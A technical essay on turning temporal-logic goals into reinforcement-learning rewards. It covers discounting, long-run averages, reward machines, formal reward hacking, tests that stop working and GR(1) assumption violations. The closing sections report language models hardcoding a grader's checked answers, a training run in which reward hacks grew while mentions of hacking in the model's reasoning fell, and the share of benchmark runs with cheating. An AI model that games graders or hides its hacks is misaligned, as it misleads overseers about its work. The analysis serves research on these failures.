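Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum or a long-run average of rewards. To use one to train a robot on a goal, someone first has to turn the goal into rewards. The rewards can depend on more than the current state. For example, a reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the history and outputs a reward at every step. It could give 1 for the robot's first delivery and 0 for later ones.

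The designer knows the goal and the building's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues require a correct translation to be optimality-preserving, which means that an algorithm can compute the rewards from this information and that every policy that is best for the rewards is also best for the goal, whatever the probabilities are. A policy can be best for the goal but not for the rewards, and this does no harm. For example, a slow policy that always delivers is best for the goal, but not for rewards that favour fast deliveries.

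Learning algorithms usually find only near-optimal policies, and a policy that is near-optimal for the rewards could still be terrible for the goal. A robust translation rules this out by guaranteeing that, for every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of optimal for the rewards is within ε of optimal for the goal.

### Discounting and delay

Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel and can choose between two routes. On the risky route, it delivers the parcel at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. On the sure route, it always delivers the parcel at step 20. The robot gets a reward of 1 on delivery, so a delivery at step n is worth γⁿ.

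With γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the sure route is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. The best policy for the rewards therefore takes the risky route, which is the wrong choice for the goal. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 0.899 and 0.980, so the best policy takes the sure route. The two routes have equal value when γ¹⁹ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.9945.

With a higher discount factor, the same problem occurs at longer delays. With γ = 0.999, the risky route is still worth more if the sure route takes 107 steps or more. This happens for any γ below 1 if the sure route is long enough.

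The error occurs only when delay and chance are both present. If every action had only one possible outcome, delivering at any time would earn more than not delivering, so this reward would work with any discount factor.

In any one finite building, a high enough discount factor also works. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical result that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, with one positional policy optimal throughout each. The policy for the last interval therefore stays optimal as the discount factor approaches 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, when the task is to reach a target, this policy maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, minimises the number of steps.

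So each building has a discount factor that works, but no single one works in all of them. An optimality-preserving translation has to work in every building, because the designer chooses γ without knowing the probabilities.

### Why no discounted reward can work

A discounted sum is continuous, but the yes-or-no score of a goal (1 for success, 0 for failure) is continuous only if the goal is clopen. If a goal is not clopen, every discounted sum differs from its yes-or-no score by at least 1/2 on some history. If the difference were always less than 1/2, the successes would be the histories where the sum is above 1/2, and the failures those where it is below. Both sets would be open because the sum is continuous, so the goal would be clopen.

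This mismatch doesn't prove that a translation is impossible, since a translation needs the right best policies but not the right scores. Alur and colleagues prove the stronger result by giving a fixed set of states, actions and labels for which no discounted reward machine is an optimality-preserving translation of "eventually reach the target".

The proof compares two buildings. In both, the robot chooses between a left door, which may lead to the recipient, and a right door, which leads to a waiting room.

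1. In building 1, the left door always leads to the recipient and the robot can never leave the waiting room. The rewards must therefore give the left-hand history a higher score than the right-hand one, by some margin.
2. In building 2, the left door occasionally leads to a dead end. The waiting room now lets the robot through to the recipient with a tiny probability at each step. Choosing the right door succeeds with probability one, so it is the only best choice for the goal.
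3. The discounted sum depends almost entirely on some finite number of initial steps. If the probability of leaving the waiting room is small enough, the robot will almost certainly still be there after those steps. The expected rewards are then nearly the same as in building 1, and the left door still earns more.

For example, with γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 on delivery, a route that delivers with probability 0.001 at each step is worth about 0.50. The risky route is worth 0.90, although it fails one time in ten.

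The proof does not rely on a reward machine having finitely many states, so the result also covers rewards that depend on the whole history so far. Alur and colleagues add that the proof is easy to adapt to closed goals such as "never enter the stairwell".

It also seems to extend to every omega-regular goal without a finite horizon, although their theorem doesn't go that far. For each such goal, Yang and colleagues' proof about PAC-learnability provides a loop and a fixed detour. Taking the detour reverses the outcome of looping forever, however many times the loop has already run. If looping forever fails and the detour leads to success, the loop can replace the waiting room and the detour the rare exit. If looping forever succeeds and the detour leads to failure, we also make the left door lead to failure in building 1, and to success with a small probability in building 2.

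A reward machine can easily translate a goal with a finite horizon H by giving a reward of 1 at step H for success, much as Yang and colleagues' learning algorithm does. The expected discounted reward is then γᴴ times the probability of success, so the same policies maximize both. Discounted reward machines can therefore translate exactly those omega-regular goals that have a finite horizon.

### Small errors in the probabilities

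Alur and colleagues also allow translations that change the environment, for example by adding states or random events. The designer must still be able to simulate the new environment without knowing the original probabilities, and each simulated step may use at most one real step. They prove that no robust translation of this kind turns "never enter the stairwell" into a discounted reward.

This is because the goal itself is sensitive to tiny errors. Suppose the robot is parked on a ramp beside the stairwell. In building 1, its brakes always hold, and driving off the ramp always ends in the stairwell. The robot should stay parked, which succeeds with probability one. In building 2, the brakes slip with probability δ at each step, and driving off reaches a safe floor with probability δ. Even if δ is one in a billion, staying parked eventually fails with probability one, so the robot should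 drive off at once. But driving off is certain to fail in building 1.

Discounted sums don't have this problem, because a small enough change in the transition probabilities has little effect on any policy's discounted reward. A policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities is therefore still nearly optimal for the true ones. If a robust translation existed, the same would be true for the stairwell goal.

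For discounted sums, a short argument also rules out translations that aren't robust, if the new environment is finite. A finite environment has only finitely many positional policies, so one of them must be optimal for infinitely many values of δ that shrink to zero. By continuity, that policy is also optimal when δ is zero. The translation would have to turn it into a policy that is best for the goal in both buildings, but no such policy exists. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust translation could exist if one simulated step could use an unlimited number of real steps.

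### An early translation and its repair

In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a way to turn LTL goals into rewards using Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. It accepts a history if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The designer picks one pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy meets the goal with probability one, then for at least one pair, every policy that is optimal for the rewards also does so, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is high enough.

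*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave a counterexample on a grid with four cells. We can think of these as a hall, two docks next to the hall, and a stairwell next to both docks. At each step the robot either rests or moves. If it moves, it enters one of the two neighbouring cells, here with probability 1/2 each. The goal is to stay at one of the docks for good and never enter the stairwell.

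The robot can succeed with probability one by moving once and then resting. But the automaton has a separate pair for each dock, and the rewards count only one pair, say dock A's. The robot then earns nothing by resting at dock B, so the best policy for the rewards is to leave. Leaving takes the robot to the stairwell half the time and back to the hall otherwise. Under this policy, the probability x of ending up at dock A satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, so x is only 2/3. Choosing dock B's pair gives the same result with the docks swapped.

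Rewarding every good transition also makes the average reward depend on how often good transitions occur, although the goal only requires that infinitely many occur. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make a good transition every ten steps with one that has a 1/2 chance of making a good transition at every step and otherwise never makes one. The second policy has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.1, but it achieves the goal with probability 1/2, while the first achieves it with probability 1.

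Their repair replaces the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a history if certain transitions, called accepting, occur infinitely often. A limit-deterministic one makes no nondeterministic choices after its first accepting transition. The robot makes the earlier choices, as extra actions. For the docking goal, it can declare at either dock that it will stay there from now on, and the automaton rejects the history if it leaves. The designer no longer has to pick a dock in advance.

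To stop frequency from mattering, Hahn and colleagues add a final state that the robot enters with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition. The robot tries to maximise its probability of reaching this state. After N accepting transitions this probability is 1 − ζᴺ, so infinitely many give probability one, however rare they are. A policy that makes only finitely many still gets some undeserved credit. Twenty accepting transitions give a probability of 0.999999 when ζ = 0.5, but only 0.002 when ζ = 0.9999.

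Hahn and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this objective is optimal for the goal once ζ is above some threshold. The threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a policy can make before it settles into its final loop, and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the unknown probabilities, so no fixed ζ makes the translation optimality-preserving. But if the goal can be met with probability one, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

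Even in that case, learning may require a high ζ. In one experiment, the robot chose between a path that had many accepting transitions but ended in a failing loop and a path that had none but ended in a successful loop. With 20,000 training episodes and low values of ζ, the learner rated the two paths equally and succeeded half the time. It found the right path only when ζ was close enough to 1.

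Several later methods have a similar parameter. Alper Kamil Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that uses a lower discount factor at accepting states than elsewhere. Yang and colleagues point out that such a score is continuous, and therefore PAC-learnable, for any fixed discount factors, but that it yields the right policies for every LTL goal only in a limit that no fixed factors reach. Alur and colleagues describe another variant that discounts only at steps with a reward. This makes a delivery at step 20 worth as much as one at step 1, so the score is no longer continuous. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proved an optimality guarantee for a discounted scheme and noted that guarantees for continuous states and actions are still an open problem.

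### Long-run averages

A delay in reaching the goal doesn't lower the long-run average reward. For "eventually deliver", the reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the first delivery. The average is then 1 if the robot ever delivers and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success. For "never enter the stairwell", the machine gives 1 at every step until the robot enters the stairwell. Alur and colleagues use these two machines to prove that open and closed goals of this kind have optimality-preserving translations. Both machines depend only on labels, so they work in any building.

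No such machine exists for recharging infinitely often. To work in every building, it would have to give a higher average reward for charging at every step than for never charging. Suppose the robot can choose between two options. Under the first, there is a probability slightly below 1 that it charges at every step, and otherwise it never charges. Under the second, it is certain to charge once every m steps. If m is large enough, the second option's average reward is close to that of never charging, so the first option earns more, even though only the second is certain to meet the goal.

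Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular building's states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that one can, for every omega-regular goal.

The machine's memory is essential. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and its reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A car that visits the station once and then idles on the road forever succeeds, and its long-run average reward is the reward for idling. A car that idles on the road without ever visiting the station has the same average, so no choice of rewards can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 only in the one-visit state.

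For the general construction, assume first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As in the synthesis method, the designer combines the building with a deterministic automaton for the goal. Giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot is in a region where it could satisfy the goal forever can fail, because if such a region contains a hall and a charger, the robot could earn full rewards by idling in the hall.

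The designer therefore fixes a plan for each such region, with one action per state. A robot that follows the plan never leaves the states the plan covers and, with probability one, visits all of them infinitely often, which satisfies the goal. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends in these states, but if the robot departs from the plan there, the rewards stop for good.

A history's average is then 1 if the robot follows one of the plans from some time on, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected average can't exceed its probability of success, because following a plan forever satisfies the goal with probability one. Almost every successful history also reaches a state covered by some plan. The robot can switch to that plan on arrival, which gives it an expected average at least as high as the original policy's probability of success. The best expected average therefore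 equals the best probability of success, and any policy whose expected average is within ε of the best also has a probability of success within ε of the best.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred and uses plans based on them. A new transition may show that a plan doesn't work, so the machine updates its plans and lets rewards start again. This can happen only finitely many times. With probability one, every possible result of an action that the robot keeps repeating eventually occurs, so any plan it follows forever satisfies the goal.

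This machine can be enormous. With ten building states, four actions and three automaton states, there are 1,200 conceivable transitions, and the machine may have to distinguish up to 2¹²⁰⁰ sets of them, a number with 362 digits. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

The translation is robust, but this doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which is about turning goals into rewards that tolerate small errors in the probabilities. Long-run averages don't tolerate such errors. In the ramp example, a reward of 1 for every step outside the stairwell leads to the same abrupt change of policy as the goal itself.

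### Average rewards without resets

Many algorithms for average rewards are guaranteed to converge only if the robot can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues point out that adding an automaton can destroy this property even if the building has it. For example, an automaton for "eventually always docked, or eventually always undocked" may commit to one alternative and be unable to switch to the other.

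They restore the property by letting the robot reset the automaton, but not the building, for a penalty. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. Rewarding frequent accepting transitions is safe here because, under Kazemi and colleagues' restrictions on the building and the goal, the robot can meet the goal either with probability one or not at all, so it never has to choose between more frequent accepting transitions and a higher probability of success.

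The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. If some positional policy resets only once every 1,000 steps on average, the penalty must exceed 1,000. The right size again depends on the building. The guarantee also covers only positional policies in the combined environment. For the docking goal, a robot following a non-positional policy could dock for one step, leave and reset, dock for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward is the same as if it had docked for good, but it fails the goal. The learning algorithm outputs only positional policies, so it avoids this case.

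Kazemi and colleagues also consider a robot that should work as much as possible while still recharging infinitely often. In their example, working for k steps between visits to the charger gives an average of k/(k + 2), so achieving the best possible average requires ever longer shifts and infinite memory. Their reward machine normally rewards work, but at random steps it switches to a penalty that lasts until the robot charges. This makes it possible to find finite-memory policies that come as close to the best average as desired.

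### Matching the level of the reward to the level of the goal

The results suggest that a reward can translate goals up to its own topological level. No published theorem describes the pattern in these terms, but the proofs support the following classification of omega-regular goals:

| Reward | Goals it can translate |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum, with a machine built for the building | Those with a finite horizon |
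| Long-run average, with a machine that reads only labels | Those that are both F-sigma and G-delta |
| Long-run average, with a machine built for the building | All |

The second row is an inference from Alur and colleagues' proofs. If an omega-regular goal is both F-sigma and G-delta, it has an automaton in which success depends only on which group of mutually reachable states the history eventually stays in. A reward of 1 at every step in the successful groups translates the goal exactly. Otherwise, some state of its automaton lies on both a successful loop and a failing one. Repeating one loop many times for each round of the other gives a history whose average reward is close to the first loop's but whose outcome can be the second's. The argument about rare charging then applies.

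A goal's topological level explains the first two rows well. A yes-or-no score is continuous exactly when its goal is clopen. If the long-run average reward exists for every history and always equals the yes-or-no score, the successful histories are those whose upper average is at least 1, which form a G-delta set. They are also those whose lower average is more than 1/2, which form an F-sigma set.

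The third row doesn't fit this explanation. Recharging infinitely often isn't F-sigma, so no lower long-run average can equal its yes-or-no score on every history. The translation for a particular building gives some histories the wrong score. For example, a robot that recharges at longer and longer intervals meets the goal but earns an average of 0. These errors are harmless because some other policy does at least as well on the goal and earns the full average.

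A matching level is not enough either. Suppose the robot has the delivery-rate goal and gets a reward of 1 per delivery, so the score and the goal use the same average. In the earlier choice between two floors, suppose the robot delivers exactly once per hundred steps on floor B. On floor A, a coin flip decides between constant deliveries and none. Floor A has the higher expected average, 0.5 compared with 0.01, but the robot has only a 50% chance of meeting its goal there and always meets it on floor B.

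With a memoryless reward, a higher-level goal can be easier to translate than a lower-level one. In the car example, a reward of 1 for each arrival at the petrol station is enough to make the car visit it infinitely often, which is a G-delta goal. Visiting exactly once is a lower-level goal, a combination of an open and a closed goal, but no memoryless average reward can translate it.

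## How goals at each level are gamed

A correct translation guarantees only that the best policies for the rewards are also best for the written goal. If the written goal leaves out something the owner wanted, the robot may neglect it, even if the translation is correct. According to the third claim, this kind of gaming gets worse as the level rises, so finite-horizon goals and continuous rewards should be the safest.

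### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The definition compares two reward functions in the same environment, a written one (the proxy) and an intended one. The pair is hackable if some policy has a higher expected written reward than another policy but a lower expected intended reward. If the pair is unhackable, changing the policy to raise the expected written reward never lowers the expected intended reward, though it may leave it the same.

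In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A written reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot picks a definite set of rooms, because the one room it leaves out is never worth more than a room it counts.

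A small change in what the owner wants can make a pair of rewards hackable. Suppose the written reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This pair is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more written reward than cleaning only the kitchen, but is worth only 2.5 to the owner.

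Even the safe pairs become hackable when policies can make random choices. For example, suppose the written reward counts the attic and bedroom, but the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. One policy cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first policy has the higher written reward, 1 compared with 0.5, but the second has the higher intended reward, 1.5 compared with 1.

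Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If the robot may use any randomized positional policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value.

For policies with memory, they give a short argument based on mixing policies, which we can draw as a picture. Each policy is a point, with its expected written reward on the horizontal axis and its expected intended reward on the vertical axis. The robot can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start to choose which one to follow. The mixture's point lies on the line between the two policies' points, so if three policies have points that aren't on one line, mixtures of them fill the whole triangle. From a point inside the triangle, we can move slightly to the right and down, which improves the written reward and makes the intended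 one worse, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The points of an unhackable pair must therefore all lie on one line. If the line slopes down, the pair is also hackable. If it is horizontal or vertical, one reward is the same for every policy, and if it slopes up, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

### Linear rewards and open sets of policies

The picture doesn't work directly for positional policies, because a robot following one can't remember the coin toss. A robot in a corridor that tosses a coin once to choose left or right, then keeps going that way, behaves very differently from one that tosses a coin at every step.

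Skalse and colleagues use visit counts instead. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times the robot takes that action in that state, with step i counting as γⁱ. The expected discounted reward is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum is over all states s and actions a, R is the reward and F is the visit count under the policy π. This is a linear function of the visit counts.

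The proof also requires an open set of policies, meaning one where we can change any policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues show that the visit counts of these policies also form an open set, so we can change them slightly in every direction that the environment allows. If two linear functions of the visit counts are not constant and don't increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

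The theorem therefore applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. The policies whose written reward is within ε of the best contain an open set, however small ε is, so considering only policies that already do well does not rule out hacking. The set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action in each state with probability at least 0.99, also contains an open set.

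These open sets are sets of policies and are unrelated to open goals. The theorem's rewards are all discounted sums, so their scores are continuous, like those of clopen goals. Low topological complexity therefore doesn't prevent hacking.

The picture for policies with memory also works for goals at any level, although Skalse and colleagues don't discuss this. It relies only on the fact that a mixture's expected score is the average of the scores of the policies it mixes, and the same is true of the probability of meeting a goal. Suppose the written goal is to be docked at step 100, and the intended goal is to be docked at step 100 without having scratched the door. Three policies have these probabilities of success:

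| Policy | Written goal | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dock carefully | 1 | 1 |
| Dock and scratch the door | 1 | 0 |
| Stay away from the dock | 0 | 0 |

The three points aren't on one line, so the pair is hackable, even though both goals have a horizon of 100 steps. For example, scratching the door does better on the written goal than tossing a coin to choose between docking carefully and staying away, but it does worse on the intended goal. The numbers in the table stay the same if we replace "be docked at step 100" with "recharge infinitely often" in both goals.

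### A finite choice of policies, and a strict definition

The result is different if the robot can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic positional ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that if these policies don't all have the same visit counts, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some nontrivial reward function that ranks the policies differently. To find one, we gradually change the original reward function into one that reverses the order of two policies. Two policies have to tie before their order can reverse, and a reward function that creates ties without reversing any order is unhackable with respect to the original.

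Such partners may be scarce. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, and therefore four deterministic positional policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of these policies, and in each of the 12, exactly two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making all four equal. The method is also of little use to designers because it starts from the intended reward function, and a designer who could write that down wouldn't need a substitute.

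The main objection to the theorem is that its definition of hacking is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues agree that it arguably is. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if the loss is tiny or the robot would never find those policies. The definition also counts policies that are good for the intended reward but bad for the written one. For example, a dishwashing reward that ignores the possibility of solving climate change probably does no harm, because a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

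A hackable pair can still lead to exactly the right policy. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on delivery, with γ = 0.99, and can take an express lift as well as the two earlier routes. The lift always delivers at step 2, so its discounted reward is about 0.98, which is higher than for either of the other routes. The rewards still rank the risky route above the slow but certain one, so the pair is hackable, but the best policy takes the lift, which is also the best choice for the goal.

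So the theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking but doesn't predict how often hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who wrote faulty rewards for nine settings and observed hacking in five. In some experiments, the written and intended rewards rise together at first, then the intended reward suddenly collapses while the written one keeps rising, so early success is weak evidence that a written reward is safe to optimise further.

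### Finite tests that stop working

People often judge a robot by a test that lasts a fixed number of steps. If the robot's policy doesn't change, such a test can be made as accurate as desired for a goal at any level. For every Borel goal, every probability distribution over histories and every ε > 0, there is a finite-horizon test that is wrong with probability at most ε.

To prove this, fix the distribution and call a goal testable if it has such a test for every ε.

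1. Every finite-horizon goal is testable, because it is its own test.
2. If a goal is testable, so is its complement, because we can swap the verdicts.
3. If the goals G₁, G₂, … are testable, so is their union. The probability of meeting at least one of the first n goals rises towards the probability of the whole union. We can therefore choose N such that the goals after the first N add at most ε/2. We test each of the first N goals with error at most ε/(2N) and pass the robot if it passes any of these tests. The total error is at most ε, and the horizon is the longest of the N horizons.

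Every Borel goal can be built from finite-horizon goals by repeating steps 2 and 3, so all of them are testable, including the delivery-rate goal and goals at the tenth level.

The horizon depends on the distribution, though, and the distribution depends on the policy. Suppose half of a company's robots never go near the stairwell, while the rest are careless and fall into it with probability 0.01 at each step. The company wants robots that never enter the stairwell, and it passes those that stay out for the first 1,000 steps. A careless robot passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the test is wrong about a randomly chosen robot with probability about 0.00002.

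The company then trains a new policy to pass the test and make as many deliveries as possible. The quickest route runs past the stairwell, so training can favour a policy that avoids the stairwell for 1,000 steps and then takes the quick route. This policy always passes the test, but if each later step carries a 0.01 risk of falling, the robot eventually falls with probability one. The test's error has risen from 0.00002 to 1, although the test itself is the same.

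Weaker optimisation does less damage. If the company picks the best-looking of 1,000 robots from the original mix, the chosen robot can be a false pass only if at least one of the 1,000 is, and the probability of that is at most about 2%. Skalse and colleagues mention a related method, quantilization, which chooses a policy at random from the best few per cent. Choosing from the top 1% of the original mix makes any mistake at most 100 times as likely. Training that finds new policies has no such limit, because it can produce histories that had probability zero before.

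The approximation theorem is standard measure theory, but using it to explain gaming is an inference, not a published result. In this explanation, a goal's level plays a limited role. A finite-horizon goal has a finite test that is right about every history. For any other goal, every finite test is wrong about at least one history. If the robot's actions alone determine what happens, some policy produces that history with certainty.

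Even this boundary matters little in practice. Staying out of the stairwell for a million steps is a finite-horizon goal, but a 1,000-step test can't verify it either, because the agent could still enter the stairwell after the test ends.

The direction of the error also matters, because gaming requires a false pass, where a robot passes the test without meeting the goal. For "eventually deliver", we can avoid false passes by passing only robots that deliver during the test. For "never enter the stairwell", which is also at the first level, a finite test can't avoid them if a robot can pass and still enter the stairwell later. A finite test can't avoid them for recharging infinitely often either, if the robot always remains able to stop recharging for good.

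### Idling and postponing

An agent can also game the written goal itself, even when no finite test is involved. A robot that never moves satisfies "never enter the stairwell", and an agent that never calls a tool obeys every rule about which tool calls must come before others. Many closed goals only forbid things, so idling is enough to satisfy them. But some closed goals require action, such as "charge at least once every eight hours", which a robot fails if it idles away from its charger. Idling can also satisfy goals at the second level. For example, a robot that starts at its dock can satisfy "from some time on, stay docked" by never leaving.

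Open goals allow a different kind of neglect. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, "eventually deliver" no longer restricts what it does, so the robot could take the parcel away again.

If a goal requires the robot to do something infinitely often, the robot can wait longer each time before doing it again. Suppose it must inspect the fire exits infinitely often, and the nth gap between inspections lasts 2ⁿ steps. If each step takes a second, the 25th gap is longer than a year. The robot still meets the goal, because there is always another inspection to come.

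The robot may have a reason to keep lengthening the gaps between charges, as in Kazemi and colleagues' example, where doing so raises its average reward. A robot with finite memory in a finite building can't keep lengthening the gaps forever, but it can still make every gap a million steps long.

The delivery-rate goal is at a higher level than "deliver infinitely often", but it leaves less room for postponement. The doubling robot's long-run average is zero, so it fails the delivery-rate goal. Some postponement is still possible. Suppose the robot can make one delivery every 50 steps, twice the required rate. It could work for one day, rest for one, work for two, rest for two, and keep doubling. At the end of each rest it has worked half the time, so its average is exactly one delivery per hundred steps. At other times the average is higher, yet the rests grow without limit. Even so, the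 higher-level goal is harder to game here, which is the opposite of what the third claim predicts.

### Making the assumptions fail

A robot can also satisfy a goal of the form "if the environment behaves, then deliver" by making the environment misbehave. Researchers have studied this problem for more than a decade in GR(1) specifications, which require a system to meet its guarantees infinitely often if the environment meets its assumptions infinitely often.

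*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives an example with two robots. The system controls the primary robot, while the secondary robot is part of the environment and is assumed to make progress. If the secondary robot is in one of three cells and the primary robot is immediately to its right, the secondary robot can't avoid getting stuck. The assumptions about its progress then fail, so the system no longer has to meet its goals.

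An assumption can fail without any gaming. According to the same paper, a designer may deliberately require nothing from the system after an input that should be impossible where the system operates.

GR(1) synthesis blocks one way for a controller to satisfy its specification by making the environment violate an assumption. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, so it can't break a guarantee now and force the environment to break an assumption later. But in a system that grants requests, the controller may still be able to make an assumption fail by never granting anything.

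One remedy is to check before synthesis that the specification is well-separated, meaning that the system can't force the environment to violate the specification's assumptions. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language and its tools, calls failure to meet this condition a common problem. The tools can show the engineer a strategy that forces a violation, along with a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem.

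*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) applies such a check, developed by Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert, to robot controllers. It works by making honest success impossible:

1. Remove the robot's starting conditions and safety guarantees, so that nothing restricts its moves.
2. Replace its remaining guarantees with one that can never hold.
3. Solve the new game. Since the robot can't meet its guarantee, it can win only by making the assumptions fail. If it can do this from a position that the environment can reach, the specification isn't well-separated.

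The software reports the problem but still lets the user synthesise a controller. This is reasonable because a robot that moves through a building can usually block a door, and the designer may want to keep some assumptions about people getting through.

The alternative is to keep the specification and restrict the strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) shows how to compute the positions from which the system can win without preventing the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. The environment is required to fulfill them only if the system's actions leave that possible.

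*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes two conditions. An assumption-preserving system never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. A best-effort system may do so only if no other system could achieve the guarantees and leave the assumptions intact. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel only by going through a door that locks behind it and traps a cleaning cart. If the specification assumes that the cart keeps moving, a best-effort robot is allowed to deliver the parcel, but an assumption-preserving robot isn't. Both conditions protect only the assumptions the designer lists, so either one lets the robot trap the cart if the specification doesn't mention it.

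GR(1) goals are generally above the second level, but goals at lower levels can be gamed the same way. "If the lift works at step 10, deliver by step 20" is a finite-horizon goal, and a robot that breaks the lift at step 5 satisfies it. Because of the "if", every history in which the assumption fails counts as a success.

### Reward hacking by language models in 2026

The reward hacking that researchers observe in language models happens at the lowest level. A model's transcript has a maximum length and the grader finishes in a fixed time, so "get a passing grade" is a finite-horizon goal. The intended goal is often finite-horizon too. Suppose a user asks for a function that gives the right output for each of 256 possible inputs, and the grader checks ten of them. The model can pass by storing only those ten answers. This works because the grader skips the other 246 inputs, which it could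 also check.

Google published some evidence from training in October 2026, in the safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, the company analysed an existing training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training:

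- Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- Terms related to hacking became 61% less common in what the model wrote.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the first figure is a fair measure of the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model mentioned hacking would have concluded that the model was improving.

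In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. The evidence comes from a small existing run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

Finished models also cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. When models face the same tasks and graders, the goals have the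 same level for all of them, so the level can't explain why some models cheat less.

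## Replacing a goal with a simpler one

An owner who can't monitor or teach a goal can often replace it with one of lower topological complexity. If the replacement is stricter, any robot that meets it also meets the original goal, but some robots that do what the owner wanted will count as failures. If the replacement is looser, a robot can meet it and still fail the original goal.

### Deadlines

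The simplest substitute is a deadline. "Deliver within k steps" is stricter than "eventually deliver" and has a finite horizon, whereas "eventually deliver" is only open. "Charge at least once in every k steps" is stricter than "recharge infinitely often", and it is closed instead of G-delta because k steps in a row without a charge make failure certain. A monitor can therefore report every failure of the new recharging goal, though it could never report success or failure for the original. The new goal still isn't PAC-learnable, because it has no fixed horizon. To make it learnable, the owner would also have to limit it to a fixed number of steps, such as the first million.

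Choosing k is difficult. Suppose the trip from the charger to the mail room and back takes 60 steps. If k is less than 60, no strategy can both deliver parcels and recharge on time. If k is ten million and a step takes a second, the robot can stay away from its charger for almost four months before it fails the goal.

In a game on a finite graph with n vertices, k = n is large enough. If the robot can guarantee recharging infinitely often, it can reach a charger from any vertex in its winning region in fewer than n moves, so every n consecutive steps can include a charge. But the lower-level game, which has a deadline, may take longer to solve because its positions must also include the number of steps since the last charge. With n = 1,000 vertices and m = 5,000 edges, solving the original game takes on the order of n², or a million, operations. Solving the lower-level game takes on the order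 of mk operations, which is half a million for k = 100 and 50 million for k = 10,000.

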